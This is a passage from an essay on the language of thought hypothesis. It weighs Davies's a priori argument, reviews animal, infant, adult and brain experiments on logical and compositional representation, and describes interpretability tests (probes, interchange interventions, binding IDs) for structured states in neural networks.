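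The conflict appears only when she also accepts Davies's argument. If the concept of a thinker is coherent, everything it applies to must satisfy the theory of that concept. She is a thinker, so if the theory requires a language of thought, she must have one. This is why Davies added the warrants for the other premises to his generalized versions.

### Do the principles block too much?

McLaughlin gives a counterexample to the generalized second principle. Suppose you know that John is in the building and in pain, and that if he is, at least one person in the building is in pain. You conclude that at least one person there is in pain. Once you accept the warrant for the first premise, you can't rationally doubt the conclusion, so the principle implies that your warrant doesn't carry over to the conclusion. But you might well learn the conclusion this way. Davies could avoid the counterexample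 by requiring that the other premises not settle the conclusion by themselves. Nina's argument would still be blocked, because the conditional alone doesn't settle whether she has a language of thought.

Wright's more serious objection is that the principle applies regardless of what kind of warrant a person has. Imagine that researchers examine thousands of thinkers and find inner sentences in every one. Nina has not been examined, but she reasons that she is a thinker too, so she probably has inner sentences. This is an ordinary prediction from a sample, and her evidence clearly supports it. But she accepts the same two premises as before, and she still can't rationally accept them while doubting the conclusion. If the principle depends only on whether these attitudes fit together, it must block this inference too.

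Davies could answer that his principle should apply only when the second premise comes from an analysis of the concept of a thinker. The principle would then not rule out the prediction, because doubting the prediction's conclusion wouldn't call the concept into question. But the principle would also no longer be the general test of rational consistency that he stated.

### Does Nina's warrant presuppose inner sentences?

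The comparison with football holds only if Nina takes a language of thought for granted when she judges that she is a thinker, and arguably she does. Suppose that all of Ruth's concepts work as her concept *bachelor* does, with a separate mechanism for each inference. According to Davies, Ruth would not be a thinker. But she might have conscious experiences like Nina's, and say "I am a thinker" just as confidently. So Nina can't tell from her awareness of her own mind that she isn't like Ruth, just as you can't tell from seeing the ball go in that you aren't watching a film rehearsal.

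If you became unsure whether a match was taking place, you would also have to become unsure whether anyone had scored. But people who become unsure about the language of thought don't become unsure whether they think, and they don't seem to be making a mistake. A six-year-old who has never considered how her mind works still knows that she is thinking about her birthday.

Nina also doesn't seem entitled to assume without evidence that she has inner sentences. Wright holds that we are entitled to some assumptions without evidence because we couldn't inquire into anything without them. For example, we have to trust some of our perceptions to check others. But psychologists who reject the language of thought hypothesis can still run experiments and draw conclusions from them. If Nina's confidence that she thinks rested on this hypothesis, to which she gives a probability of 0.6, that confidence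 should fall to about 0.6. It obviously shouldn't, so her warrant probably doesn't rest on the hypothesis.

James Pryor has challenged Wright's approach in a related case. G. E. Moore held up his hands and argued that, since here was one hand and here was another, there must be an external world. Wright thinks Moore's experience supports his premise only if he is already entitled to believe in an external world, so the warrant can't pass to the conclusion. Pryor replies that if you seem to see a hand and have no reason to doubt it, you are immediately justified in believing there is one, without first needing a reason to believe in an external world. Moore's argument can therefore give someone a reason to accept its conclusion, even though it won't persuade a person who already doubts that conclusion.

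On Pryor's view, Nina's awareness of thinking immediately justifies her in believing that she is a thinker, and nothing in the football case stops that justification from passing to her conclusion. This would return us to the third way out and McLaughlin's challenge. But according to *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, Davies endorsed Pryor's account of perceptual justification in 2004, at least for the sake of argument. He can do so because he is asking what it takes to settle an open question. Someone may be justified in ignoring a possibility without evidence against it, but once she asks whether it is real, she needs evidence that bears on it. Nina's awareness of thinking does not seem to bear on whether she is built like Ruth.

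### Does blocking the inference remove the discomfort?

Even if Davies is right about transmission, Nina's premises still entail her conclusion. In Nuccetelli's collection, McKinsey argues that his own puzzle survives for this reason. Nobody could first learn "P" by inferring it from "P and Q", because a warrant for "P and Q" already requires one for "P". But anyone who knows "P and Q" a priori must also know "P" a priori. So when transmission fails, a person can still know the conclusion, even though her knowledge doesn't come from the inference.

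Wright answers by distinguishing a warrant that someone earns by finding evidence from an entitlement to assume something without evidence. On his account, we have only an unearned entitlement to assume that our concept of water is in good order, and that the world is as it must be for us to have that concept. He thinks this entitlement is harmless, although it would be paradoxical if we could earn knowledge of our surroundings by reflection. Jessica Brown doubts that this solves the problem, because Wright still allows people an a priori warrant for the conclusion, and it seemed absurd that anyone could have one.

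The probabilities also don't change, because the calculation didn't depend on how Nina came to hold her beliefs. If she is almost certain of both premises, she must be almost certain that she has a language of thought, whether or not her warrants transmit. Davies accepts a version of this point. He says that by following an argument we can learn that we are rationally committed to its conclusion, even when the argument doesn't settle whether the conclusion is true.

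But it is uncomfortable to be told both that you must be confident about how your brain works and that you haven't settled the matter. Davies's principles restrict what Nina can claim to have established by reasoning, but they don't make it easier for her to keep an open mind while she waits for the scientific evidence.

### What contrary evidence should change

We can make more progress by considering the three statements in Nina's argument separately. She may know one of them a priori without knowing the others that way, and evidence from neuroscience should affect them differently.

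The antecedent, that Nina is a thinker, should hardly change. It has the best claim to be strongly a priori, because it is true whenever anyone thinks it. Neuroscientists could show that thinking is very different from what she imagined, but it is hard to see how they could convince her that she had never thought, since she would have to follow their reasoning.

The consequent, that she has a language of thought, should become less probable. How much less depends on the quality of the evidence and on how probable she thought it beforehand. Davies's argument may give her some reason to start with a higher probability, so reflection can help answer the question without settling it. A finding that the brain uses no digital symbols would refute Classical LOT, but it wouldn't be relevant here because Davies's argument doesn't require them. A finding that people's inferences about different bachelors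 have no common cause would be more damaging.

Nina should therefore lose most of her confidence in the conditional that if she is a thinker, she has a language of thought. Suppose new evidence lowers her probability that she has a language of thought from 0.6 to 0.1, while she stays 0.99 sure that she thinks. By the same calculation as before, her probability for the conditional can be at most 0.11. So even if she came to believe the conditional by reflection alone, it is at best weakly a priori, because evidence about brains can outweigh her reasons for it.

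Davies anticipates the objection that if we would reject his argument on learning that the world doesn't fit our concept of a thinker, perhaps we should reject it already. He replies that he may have described our present concept correctly even if the world turns out not to fit it. Chemists correctly said that their concept of an atom included being indivisible, even though the things they called atoms turned out to be divisible. This is a reasonable defence of Davies's analysis of the concept, but it doesn't help Nina much. She wants to use the conditional to find out about herself, so it has to be true of her as well as part of her concept.

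Favourable evidence would also support some of Davies's claims more than others. If neuroscientists found inner sentences in every human brain they examined, Nina could be much more confident that she has them, and so that she isn't a thinker who lacks them. But this wouldn't show that every possible thinker must have them, just as finding a heart in every human doesn't show that nothing could live without one. A single clear case of a thinker with no language of thought, however, would refute the claim that thinking requires one.

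## What do experiments on people, infants, animals and brains show?

Before experimenters can find inner sentences in a baby or a baboon, they have to decide what would count as one. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest looking for six marks:

- *Discrete constituents.* The parts come apart, as "red" does from "a red dog".
- *Role-filler independence.* A role is a position in a structure, and a filler is what occupies it. John is the same filler in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the role of the one who loves is the same whoever fills it.
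- *Predicate-argument structure.* Applying a predicate, such as "smokes", to an argument, such as "John", gives something true or false.
- *Logical operators.* The system has symbols for "not", "or" and "if" that work in the same way whatever they combine with.
- *Inferential promiscuity.* The mind can draw conclusions from the representation automatically, without the help of a spoken language.
- *Abstract content.* A symbol can stand for bottles in general, without specifying a shape or colour.

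Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim that these six marks tend to occur together, so finding one in a system makes it more likely that the system has the others. This is weaker than a definition, since a language of thought might lack some of the marks and other formats might have some. The hypothesis would survive, for example, if a creature turned out to have no symbol for "or". But it is easier to test than a definition, because researchers can look for one mark at a time without first agreeing on which are essential. If the marks were unrelated and each occurred in three out of ten of the mind's systems, all six would occur together in only about one system in 1,400 (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007). If researchers kept finding them together, they would need an explanation, and inner sentences would provide one.

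### Two cups

The Stoic logician Chrysippus described a dog chasing a rabbit to a place where three paths meet. The dog sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the rabbit took one of the three paths and didn't take the first or the second, so it took the third. Chrysippus decided that the dog was doing something simpler. Logicians call the pattern "A or B; not A; so B" a disjunctive syllogism, and it is a natural test for logical operators because it uses both "or" and "not".

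In *Inferences About the Location of Food in the Great Apes*, Call (2004) ran a version with 12 chimpanzees, 8 gorillas, 6 orangutans and 4 bonobos. He put food in one of two cups, then let the apes look inside a cup or hear him shake it. As a group, they chose the cup with the food even when he had shown or shaken only the empty one. Call's control tests indicated that the apes weren't simply attracted to noisy cups or avoiding silent ones. In *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood*, Mody and Carey (2016) found that 23-month-olds also go to the other cup when they see that one is empty.

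Apes that seem to reason by exclusion may just be avoiding an empty cup. *Inferences by exclusion in the great apes* (2006) reports a test of this idea with two kinds of food, each in its own container. The experimenter removed one item, showed it to the ape and threw it away. Apes preferred the container that still had food, even if they had never seen that the other was empty.

A more serious rival explanation is that an ape has two separate thoughts, that there may be food in A and that there may be food in B. When she sees that A is empty, she drops the first thought and acts on the second. On this account, she hasn't concluded that the food must be in B, and she doesn't need an "or" to connect the two possibilities.

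### Four cups

Mody and Carey designed a test to distinguish this ape from one who reasons by exclusion. The experimenter hides one sticker in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, then shows the child that A is empty. A child who reasons by exclusion should choose B, because she knows it contains a sticker, while C and D each have only an even chance. A child with four separate thoughts about where a sticker may be should choose B only a third of the time. Three-year-olds chose B more often than chance. Two-and-a-half-year-olds did not, although they passed the two-cup test.

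In 2021 Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw repeated the experiment, and this time even children of two and a half chose B about 72% of the time. But a child could do this by picking the other cup from whichever pair the experimenter had just handled. The researchers therefore added trials in which A turned out to contain a sticker, which a sock puppet took away. Now B had to be empty, so the child should move to the other pair. Only the five-year-olds succeeded in both kinds of trial. One suggestion is that younger children don't rule out B after a sticker is found in A because they understand "A or B" in a sense that allows both. But they saw only one sticker go into each pair, which is enough to work out that B is empty.

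In *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*, Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023) gave both kinds of trial to chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, who chose a cup by pulling a rope. In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, Jones and Call (2025) tested 19 apes of four species at an English zoo. The table compares their choices with those three imaginary choosers would make.

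| Chooser | Chooses B when A is empty | Moves to C or D when A had food |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons by exclusion | Always | Always |
| Treats each cup as a separate possibility | 33% | 67% |
| Stays with the pair just handled | Always | Never |
| Chimpanzees tested by Engelmann and colleagues | 48% | 85% |
| Apes tested by Jones and Call | 40% | 69% |

The apes in the English zoo did only slightly better than chance. The chimpanzees in Uganda clearly learned something from the first cup, but they didn't treat B as a certainty. Their choices resemble those of an animal that picks each cup in proportion to its chance of holding food. When A is empty, that chance is 1 for B and ½ for each of C and D, so the animal would choose B half the time:

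$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The same rule predicts a result from a test with three cups. One cup certainly held food, and the other two each had an even chance of holding food. The chimpanzees chose the certain cup 51% of the time. Engelmann and colleagues therefore think non-deductive explanations fit their results best.

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey have proposed an even simpler thinker. She guesses where each item is, treats the guess as a fact and revises it only if she sees that it is wrong. She would also choose B half the time, because she would be equally sure about one cup in each pair. But chimpanzees seem to know when they are guessing. When each of two boxes had its own rope, they usually pulled both ropes if the boxes were opaque and only one if they could see inside. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize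 that their guesses could be wrong* (2024), Jones and Call let chimpanzees choose one of two cups, then opened and removed the other. The chimpanzees could keep their unopened cup or exchange it for half a piece of food. They took the half piece more often if the discarded cup had contained the food, so they understood that what was in one cup affected what was in the other.

One young orangutan in the English zoo seemed to do much better. In a version where the apes opened the first cup themselves, she left the pair only 8% of the time when that cup was empty, and about 90% of the time when it held food. But she could have been following a rule to switch pairs after finding food and stay after finding none. Jones and Call tested this by mixing in trials with both pieces of food in the same pair, so the right choice after finding food was to stay. The apes who had done well before could no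 longer solve even the ordinary trials, and the orangutan made some of the mistakes that rule would produce. Jones and Call don't think this settles whether apes can reason, because four cups and changing arrangements demand a lot of memory and attention.

The strongest result with an animal comes from Griffin, a grey parrot who found the cashew on nearly every trial in a modified version of the four-cup test. Irene Pepperberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that he did better than five-year-old children. But Griffin is only one bird, and he is not a good example of thought without language, because Pepperberg has spent years teaching him to use English words.

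### Do infants reason by exclusion?

Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) showed twelve-month-olds two objects, such as a snake and a ball, then hid both and moved one into a cup without letting the infants see which. When the snake appeared from behind a screen, the ball had to be in the cup. The infants looked longer, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise, if the cup contained the wrong object. During the period when they could work out the answer, their pupils widened and they looked toward the hidden object. Adults did the same when solving the problem.

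Leahy and Carey's guesser might also pass this test, since she might guess that the cup contains the ball or revise her guess when she sees the snake. Cesana-Arlotti, Kovács and Téglás (2020), in *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, reply with a calculation about one of their experiments, in which infants had to work out by exclusion which of two objects a person was choosing before they could learn which one the person liked. A guesser would be right at first half the time. If she guessed again at random whenever the evidence contradicted her, she would be right in half of the remaining cases, or 75% of the time overall. The person would therefore seem to her to choose the other object a quarter of the time. Earlier research had found that infants don't attribute a preference to anyone so inconsistent, yet the infants in this experiment did attribute one. The calculation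 assumes that a guesser may repeat a guess she has just seen refuted. A guesser who always switched would be right every time, but she would be hard to distinguish from someone who reasons by exclusion.

*The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy* (Feiman, Mody and Carey, 2022) reports five studies of infants and places this use of negation later, at around 17 months. Words may also help children reason by exclusion. Two-and-a-half-year-olds passed a test of exclusion after brief training in which they heard sentences such as "There is no coin in this cup", while those who only saw the empty cup during training failed. Carey (2023), replying to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, concludes that animals and infants who haven't learned a language probably don't make logical inferences.

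Even if infants do reason by exclusion, they may not have a symbol for "or". In *A Continuity in Logical Development* (2024), Cesana-Arlotti and Justin Halberda note that a mind could represent the alternatives as a list of models, only one of which can be right. An infant might imagine one scene with the snake in the cup and another with the ball in it, then discard the first when she sees the snake elsewhere. She would be right to conclude that the ball is in the cup, but she would need only two pictures and a way to reject one, not a sentence-like representation. None of the cup tests can rule this out, because they measure what someone concludes, not how she represents the alternatives.

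### What adults keep track of

We can learn more about format from studies of vision, because they can show which parts of a representation people lose or confuse. People tracking several moving objects keep an object file for each, a temporary representation that stores information about the object as it moves. In a typical experiment, two shapes appear on a screen with a different letter in each. The letters vanish, the shapes move, and a letter appears in one of them. People identify the letter faster if the same shape contained it before, so they must have stored it with the shape and not just with its place on the screen.

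Gordon and Irwin found that this advantage persists when the first item is a picture of an apple and the second is the word "apple". Seeing "bread" doesn't give the same help with "butter", so the effect isn't just association between related ideas. The file apparently stores that the object is an apple, without all the details of how it looked. People can also forget an object's colour while remembering its orientation, or the other way round. When two objects pass close together, people may attribute the number they saw on one to the other. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take such swaps as evidence of role-filler independence, since the representation of the number stays the same when it is attached to a different object.

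These results are hard to explain if people store each object as a picture. But the visual system might keep separate records of colours and orientations, and tag each record with the object it belongs to. People could then lose a record or tag it with the wrong object. This system has reusable parts, but it doesn't obviously have subjects and predicates.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that object files distinguish what identifies an object from what is merely true of it, much as "that spherical object is red" differs from "that red object is spherical". For example, people rely on an object's position to keep track of it, but they can often follow it when its colour changes, even though they also record the change. The distinction is real, but a cloakroom attendant makes a similar one when he finds your coat by its number and also remembers that it is brown. We need further evidence that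 object files combine position and colour into a representation that can be true or false.

The evidence for inference in adults is better. In 2021 Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham told people they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy if they saw a green circle, and malicious if they saw a purple pentagon. Both adjectives occurred with his name, so association alone should have left people neutral. But after seeing the pentagon they had a negative attitude to him, even on a test of quick, automatic reactions, which suggests they had combined the conditional with what they saw. This is good evidence that automatic thinking is sensitive to logical form, though the participants had received the premises in English.

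### Shapes that take longer to describe

Marie Amalric and colleagues (2017) showed people a ring of eight dots that lit up one at a time and asked them to guess where the next light would appear. The researchers invented a small formal language to describe the sequences. A sequence that moves one dot clockwise at every step can be described by a short rule, while one without any pattern requires a list of all eight positions. The complexity of a sequence's description in this language predicted where people made mistakes.

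Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *A language of thought for the mental representation of geometric shapes*, applied the idea to drawings. Their language has instructions for tracing lines and curves and for repeating earlier steps, and they measured a shape's complexity by the length of the shortest program that would draw it. People studied each shape for as long as they liked, then tried to recognize it after a brief delay. Shapes with longer programs took longer to study and to recognize. A mental photograph of a square should take as much storage as one of an irregular four-sided figure, so the result suggests that people use something more like a program.

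However, the length of a description depends on the language. A square takes one word in a language that has a word for it, and several instructions in a language that can only draw lines and turn corners. A language might therefore fit researchers' results only because they chose its vocabulary to match. They can reduce this risk by testing the language on other tasks and other people. In 2021 Sablé-Meyer and colleagues asked people to find the odd one out among six four-sided figures. French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults in Namibia, who had no formal education and no words for geometric shapes, all did better when the figures were regular. Baboons did no better with regular figures, even after extensive training.

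Sablé-Meyer's team found that a model that listed geometric properties, such as right angles and parallel sides, matched people better than the image-recognition networks they tried. That comparison is now much less convincing, because Declan Campbell and colleagues reported in 2024 that large pre-trained networks respond to geometric regularity more like people do.

People may also need more effort for things with long descriptions without having those descriptions in their heads. A winding road takes longer to describe than a straight one, and longer to drive, but the driver needn't be following a description. The experiments make it likely that people exploit repetition and symmetry, and Sablé-Meyer's programs are a good hypothesis about how. But the experiments don't show whether the brain stores anything with separable instructions.

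### Who did it, and to whom?

In *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex* (2015), Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, to scan people reading sentences such as "The grandfather kicked the baby" and "The baby kicked the grandfather." These two sentences contain the same words, so a brain region that registered only which words occurred would respond to both in the same way. Frankland and Greene found a region of the left temporal lobe whose activity depended on who did what to whom. The patterns there also predicted how strongly the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, would respond.

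Their second experiment found two neighbouring areas within this region. Activity in one carried information about who performed the action, and activity in the other about who it was done to. Frankland and Greene compared these areas to a computer's registers, which are fixed places that hold changing values. In a study published in 2020, they found that this region's representation of a woman as the one acting is shared across verbs. An area at the front of the brain instead distinguished a woman who chases from a woman who is chased.

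This is some of the best evidence that the brain separates roles from one another. It is weaker evidence for role-filler independence, which also requires the brain to represent a filler the same way when its role changes. We could learn from one area that the grandfather kicked someone, and from the other that someone kicked him, even if the two areas represented him in unrelated ways. The brain would then have separate symbols for the grandfather as kicker and as victim.

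Even if researchers can read information from an area, the rest of the brain may not use it. The link with the amygdala suggests that it does, though something else could have influenced both regions. To find out, researchers would have to change the activity that represents the grandfather and see whether people misunderstood who had kicked whom. Because the participants were reading, the two areas might also serve the understanding of language and play no part in thought without words.

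### Does the brain have the hardware?

Piccinini goes further and argues that neuroscience rules out Classical LOT, the version on which the mind computes with digital symbols. Such a mind would need hardware that can store and process strings of digits. Neurons communicate largely by brief electrical pulses called spikes. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that spikes affect the neurons receiving them mainly through their rate and timing, which vary by degrees. If so, a train of spikes isn't a string of digits, even though each spike either occurs or doesn't. Fodor had agreed in correspondence with Piccinini in 2005 that neural processes appear to be nondigital, and concluded that they weren't computations at all.

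Defenders of the classical view reply that this concerns only implementation. The same program can run on very different machines, and a computer chip processes digits even though its voltages also vary continuously. David Marr's influential account of the mind encourages this reply by distinguishing three levels: what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Psychologists could then discover the algorithm and leave the physical parts to neuroscientists.

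Piccinini answers that Marr left out a level. An architecture, such as a processor connected to a memory, lies between the algorithm and the physical parts. A system can follow an algorithm only if its architecture can perform the steps. Engineers can identify the circuits in a chip that push each voltage into one of two ranges and keep the results in order. If the brain computed with digits, it should have components that do the same, and Piccinini thinks we know enough about neurons to say it has none.

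Piccinini is right that evidence about the brain can count against an algorithm, but his conclusion depends on how thoroughly neuroscientists have searched for digital symbols. Randy Gallistel, for example, suspects that memories are stored in molecules inside neurons, perhaps in RNA. A strand of RNA is a string of four types of unit, so it meets Piccinini's definition of digital, but nobody has shown that people think with it. For now, neuroscience seems to make Classical LOT improbable rather than refute it. The behavioural experiments can't counter the evidence from neuroscience, since none of them tests whether the mind's symbols are digital.

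Piccinini proposes a Nonclassical LOT, which doesn't use digits, and thinks the evidence supports it only for thinking that is closely connected with language. If twelve-month-olds really reason with "or" and "not", his proposal is too narrow.

### How far does the evidence reach?

Abstract content is the mark with the widest support. Bumblebees can recognize by sight an object that they have only felt in the dark, so their representation of its shape isn't tied to one sense. But abstract content alone is little evidence of structure, because a dashboard oil light has it too, and the light's signal has no parts.

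There is good evidence that adults' representations have discrete constituents, and reasonable evidence that the same constituent can move from one object to another. This supports the claim that some of people's inner states are structured, at least by the weaker standard, which doesn't require each part to have its own place. Kurdi and Dunham's experiment also supports the claim that this structure affects what adults conclude. Preverbal infants can forget what an object looked like while still keeping track of it, so their object files seem to have separable parts too. We know much less about how their representations of "or" and "not" work, if they have any.

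The evidence for sentence-like representations in other animals is mostly behavioral, and maps or other formats might also explain the behavior. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, argues that honeybee navigation is systematic and that this gives us a reason to attribute a kind of language of thought to bees. But maps are also systematic, and they are especially well suited to navigation.

Few studies have directly tested Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' claim that the six marks go together. Their evidence comes from different systems in different creatures: abstract content in bees, constituents in adult vision, and logical operators in children and parrots. They know of no research on whether object files, their best example, contain logical operators. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, doubts that even human thinking fits three of the marks: discrete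 constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators. Another reply, *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), suggests that inner sentences may be a useful simplification of mechanisms that are only partly language-like. To answer these critics, researchers would need to test one system in one kind of creature for all six marks and report any they failed to find.

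## How can one test whether a network's internal states have parts?

Frankland and Greene could tell from readers' brain activity who had kicked whom in a sentence, but they couldn't alter that activity to see whether the readers would then misunderstand the sentence. Researchers can do this kind of test on an artificial network, because they can record every activation, replace any of them with another value, and run the network again on the same sentence.

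### Why correct answers are not enough

In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) use Evans's language of a hundred sentences to show that one can't tell from correct answers whether a speaker works out meanings compositionally. Linguists have usually tried to solve this problem by testing people on combinations they haven't met before.

That is harder with language models, because they are trained on so much text that testers can rarely be certain a combination is new to them. Millière and Buckner don't think that language models are literally Block's machine, since they write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text and can memorize only so much. But a model can still get the right answer by a shortcut. If it continues "The keys to the cabinets" with "are", it may have identified "keys" as the subject, or it may have matched the verb to the nearest noun.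 Testers therefore use "The keys to the cabinet", where matching the nearest noun gives the wrong verb. This excludes one shortcut, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

### Information and use

According to Millière and Buckner, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the network uses the information. They explain how to test both conditions, using singular and plural subjects as an example.

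Researchers test the information condition with a probe. They run the model on many sentences, record the activations at one layer, and train a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. Then they test the classifier on sentences it hasn't seen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the layer has three activations and the probe has learned to report a plural subject whenever

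$$x_1 + x_2 > 0$$

"The keys to the cabinet" produces (3, 1, 5), so the total is 4 and the probe correctly classifies the subject as plural. If the probe is equally accurate on other new sentences, the layer encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

The model might not use the information the probe detects. To test whether it does, researchers could change the activations to (1, −1, 5). The first two now sum to zero, so the probe can no longer tell singular from plural, while the third is unchanged. If the model chooses the right verb less often after the edit, it was relying on what the edit removed. Karim Lasri and colleagues reported such a result in 2022: when they erased information about number from a model, its verbs agreed less well with their subjects. A more demanding test changes the activations to (−1, −3, 5), which the probe reads as singular. If the model uses the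 same information, it should then write "is".

The same method can help explain mistakes. If the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether the probe classifies the subject as plural. If it does, and changing the activations to singular corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject. But we also need a reason to call the inner state mistaken. A frog's brain may respond to bees as well as flies, and we could say the response correctly represents "fly or bee". Millière and Buckner note that many theories of representation avoid this problem by appealing to a state's function, which can come from evolution or training. A language model has to predict verbs, so training would favour states that track whether the subject is plural.

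A state can carry information and be used without having parts. A car's oil light, for example, carries information about the oil, and the driver uses it. To show that "plural" is a constituent, researchers would also have to show that the model represents it in much the same way for keys and for dogs, and that changing it leaves the rest of the thought unchanged. If they change "plural" to "singular" when the model is representing keys, the model should go on to write about a single key.

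### Copying a state from one run to another

In an interchange intervention, researchers replace a state with the one that the same network has when it processes a different input. This makes it less likely that they will give the network a value that it would never produce by itself. Suppose they suspect that a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them and storing the result in a particular group of units. They could test this as follows:

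1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. It answers 15. Record the state of the units that supposedly hold the sum of the first two numbers.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the state of those units with the recorded one.
4. Compare the answer with what the suspected algorithm predicts. The units should now hold 9 instead of 3, so the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12.

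| Answer after the swap | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 12 | The units hold what the network needs to know about the first two numbers, and later steps use it |
| 6 | Later steps don't depend on these units, or other units hold a copy |
| 15 | The units already hold information about all three numbers |
| Something else | The algorithm is wrong, or the swap disrupted the network |

An answer of 12 is good evidence because neither input would normally produce it. It could still be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction is right. Even then, the units might hold 4 and 5 separately, and the network might add them later. Researchers can check this by comparing the units' state for 4 and 5 with their state for 2 and 7 to see if it is the same.

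A failure is harder to interpret. The network may not use the algorithm, or it may use it but store the sum elsewhere or spread it over units that also have other functions.

### Who loves what?

A network that reads "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie" has to keep the right name with the right food. Simply adding up the four vectors for the names and foods would lose this information. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that language models solve the problem by adding a tag to each vector:

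$$h_{\text{Pete}} = v_{\text{Pete}} + t_1 \qquad h_{\text{jam}} = v_{\text{jam}} + u_1$$

$$h_{\text{Ann}} = v_{\text{Ann}} + t_2 \qquad h_{\text{pie}} = v_{\text{pie}} + u_2$$

The tag *t*₁ is paired with *u*₁, and *t*₂ with *u*₂. Swapping only *t*₁ and *t*₂ should make the model answer that Pete loves pie. Feng and Steinhardt called the tags binding IDs and found evidence of them in every sufficiently large model they examined from two families, Pythia and LLaMA. The tags matter here because they would be separable from the names, so the same tag could go with Ann in one text and Pete in another.

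But Feng and Steinhardt used only two or three pairs at a time. After their work, the prevailing view was that a model finds the relevant pair's position in the list and then retrieves the answer from that position. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this view on lists of twenty groups and found that it often failed.

Their method is easiest to see with four pairs. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the model's state at the end of the second question into the same place in the first, just before the model would retrieve the answer. The new answer depends on what this state contains:

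| What the copied state contains | Answer to the first question |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second in the list) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tea |

They found all three mechanisms. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model, position determined the answer when the copied state pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from nearby groups. The model relied more on the name or the pointer there, depending on word order. To answer "What does Tim love?", it could look for the food whose state contained information about Tim. For questions like "Who loves tea?", it used a pointer, because it reads from left to right and its state for "Tim" can't contain information about a word that comes later.

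A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would produce the same result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text didn't mention. The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied the state from the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it from the next layer. So the earlier state seems to have pointed to a word in the text, and the later one contained the answer.

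They then combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the position *i*ₚ, so it gives some support to neighbouring groups. The other terms support only the group picked out by the name or by the pointer. A bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights and the width of the curve to the model's behaviour. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 on average. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely. These scores come from one model and one task, but the same mixture appeared in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

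The models' representation of position spreads over several places, unlike a computer's memory address, which picks out exactly one. This is evidence against digital symbols, at least for position. The mechanism that uses names is more like a reusable word, since it works wherever Ann's pair is in the list. However, the researchers copied the whole state at the end of the question. We can learn from their results what information the state contained, but much less about whether that information came in separable parts.

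### Following a chain of variables

In a program that sets *b* = 8, *q* = *b* and *z* = *q*, finding the value of *z* takes three steps. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a small transformer to solve problems like this one. Each program had seventeen lines, some of them irrelevant, and finding the answer took one to four steps.

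The network learned in three stages:

- For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer should be a digit. It was right about 12% of the time, close to chance.
- Between about 1,200 and 14,000 steps, its accuracy rose to 56%. It had learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, because longer chains tended to start there.
- Later in training it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy on new programs eventually passed 99.9%.

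Someone who saw only the score of 56% might have concluded that the network could follow chains but made many mistakes.

Wu and colleagues ran the trained network on pairs of programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. They copied one state at a time from the second program's run into the first's and checked whether the answer changed to the new number. In a chain like the one above, they could follow the number from the 8 to the *b* in *q* = *b*, then to the *q* in *z* = *q*, and finally to the question. One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, took part in both the second and third steps. This is some evidence of the common mechanism that Davies asks for, because the network didn't use an entirely separate process for each link.

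But the network also kept its old shortcut of often sending the number straight to the end, without following the chain, when the answer was on the first line. So it could reach correct answers in different ways, depending on where the number was. In an analysis of four-step programs, the swaps stopped having an effect after the second step, although the network still solved these programs. Its method was probably more complicated than passing a number along a chain.

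The best evidence of parts comes from swaps that replaced only part of a state. The researchers identified 10 directions in the network's activations that predicted the number on a line, and 26 that predicted the variable. A direction is a pattern across many units, like *x*₁ + *x*₂ in the probe example. Swapping only the number directions had the predicted effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the variable directions did so 87.08% of the time. The researchers could therefore change the number in the network's state without changing the rest. This fits the weaker standard for constituents, which only have to be recoverable from the whole. The result shows that a transformer can learn such states from half a million artificial programs, but not that chatbots have learned them from ordinary text.

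### Combining a new function with new words

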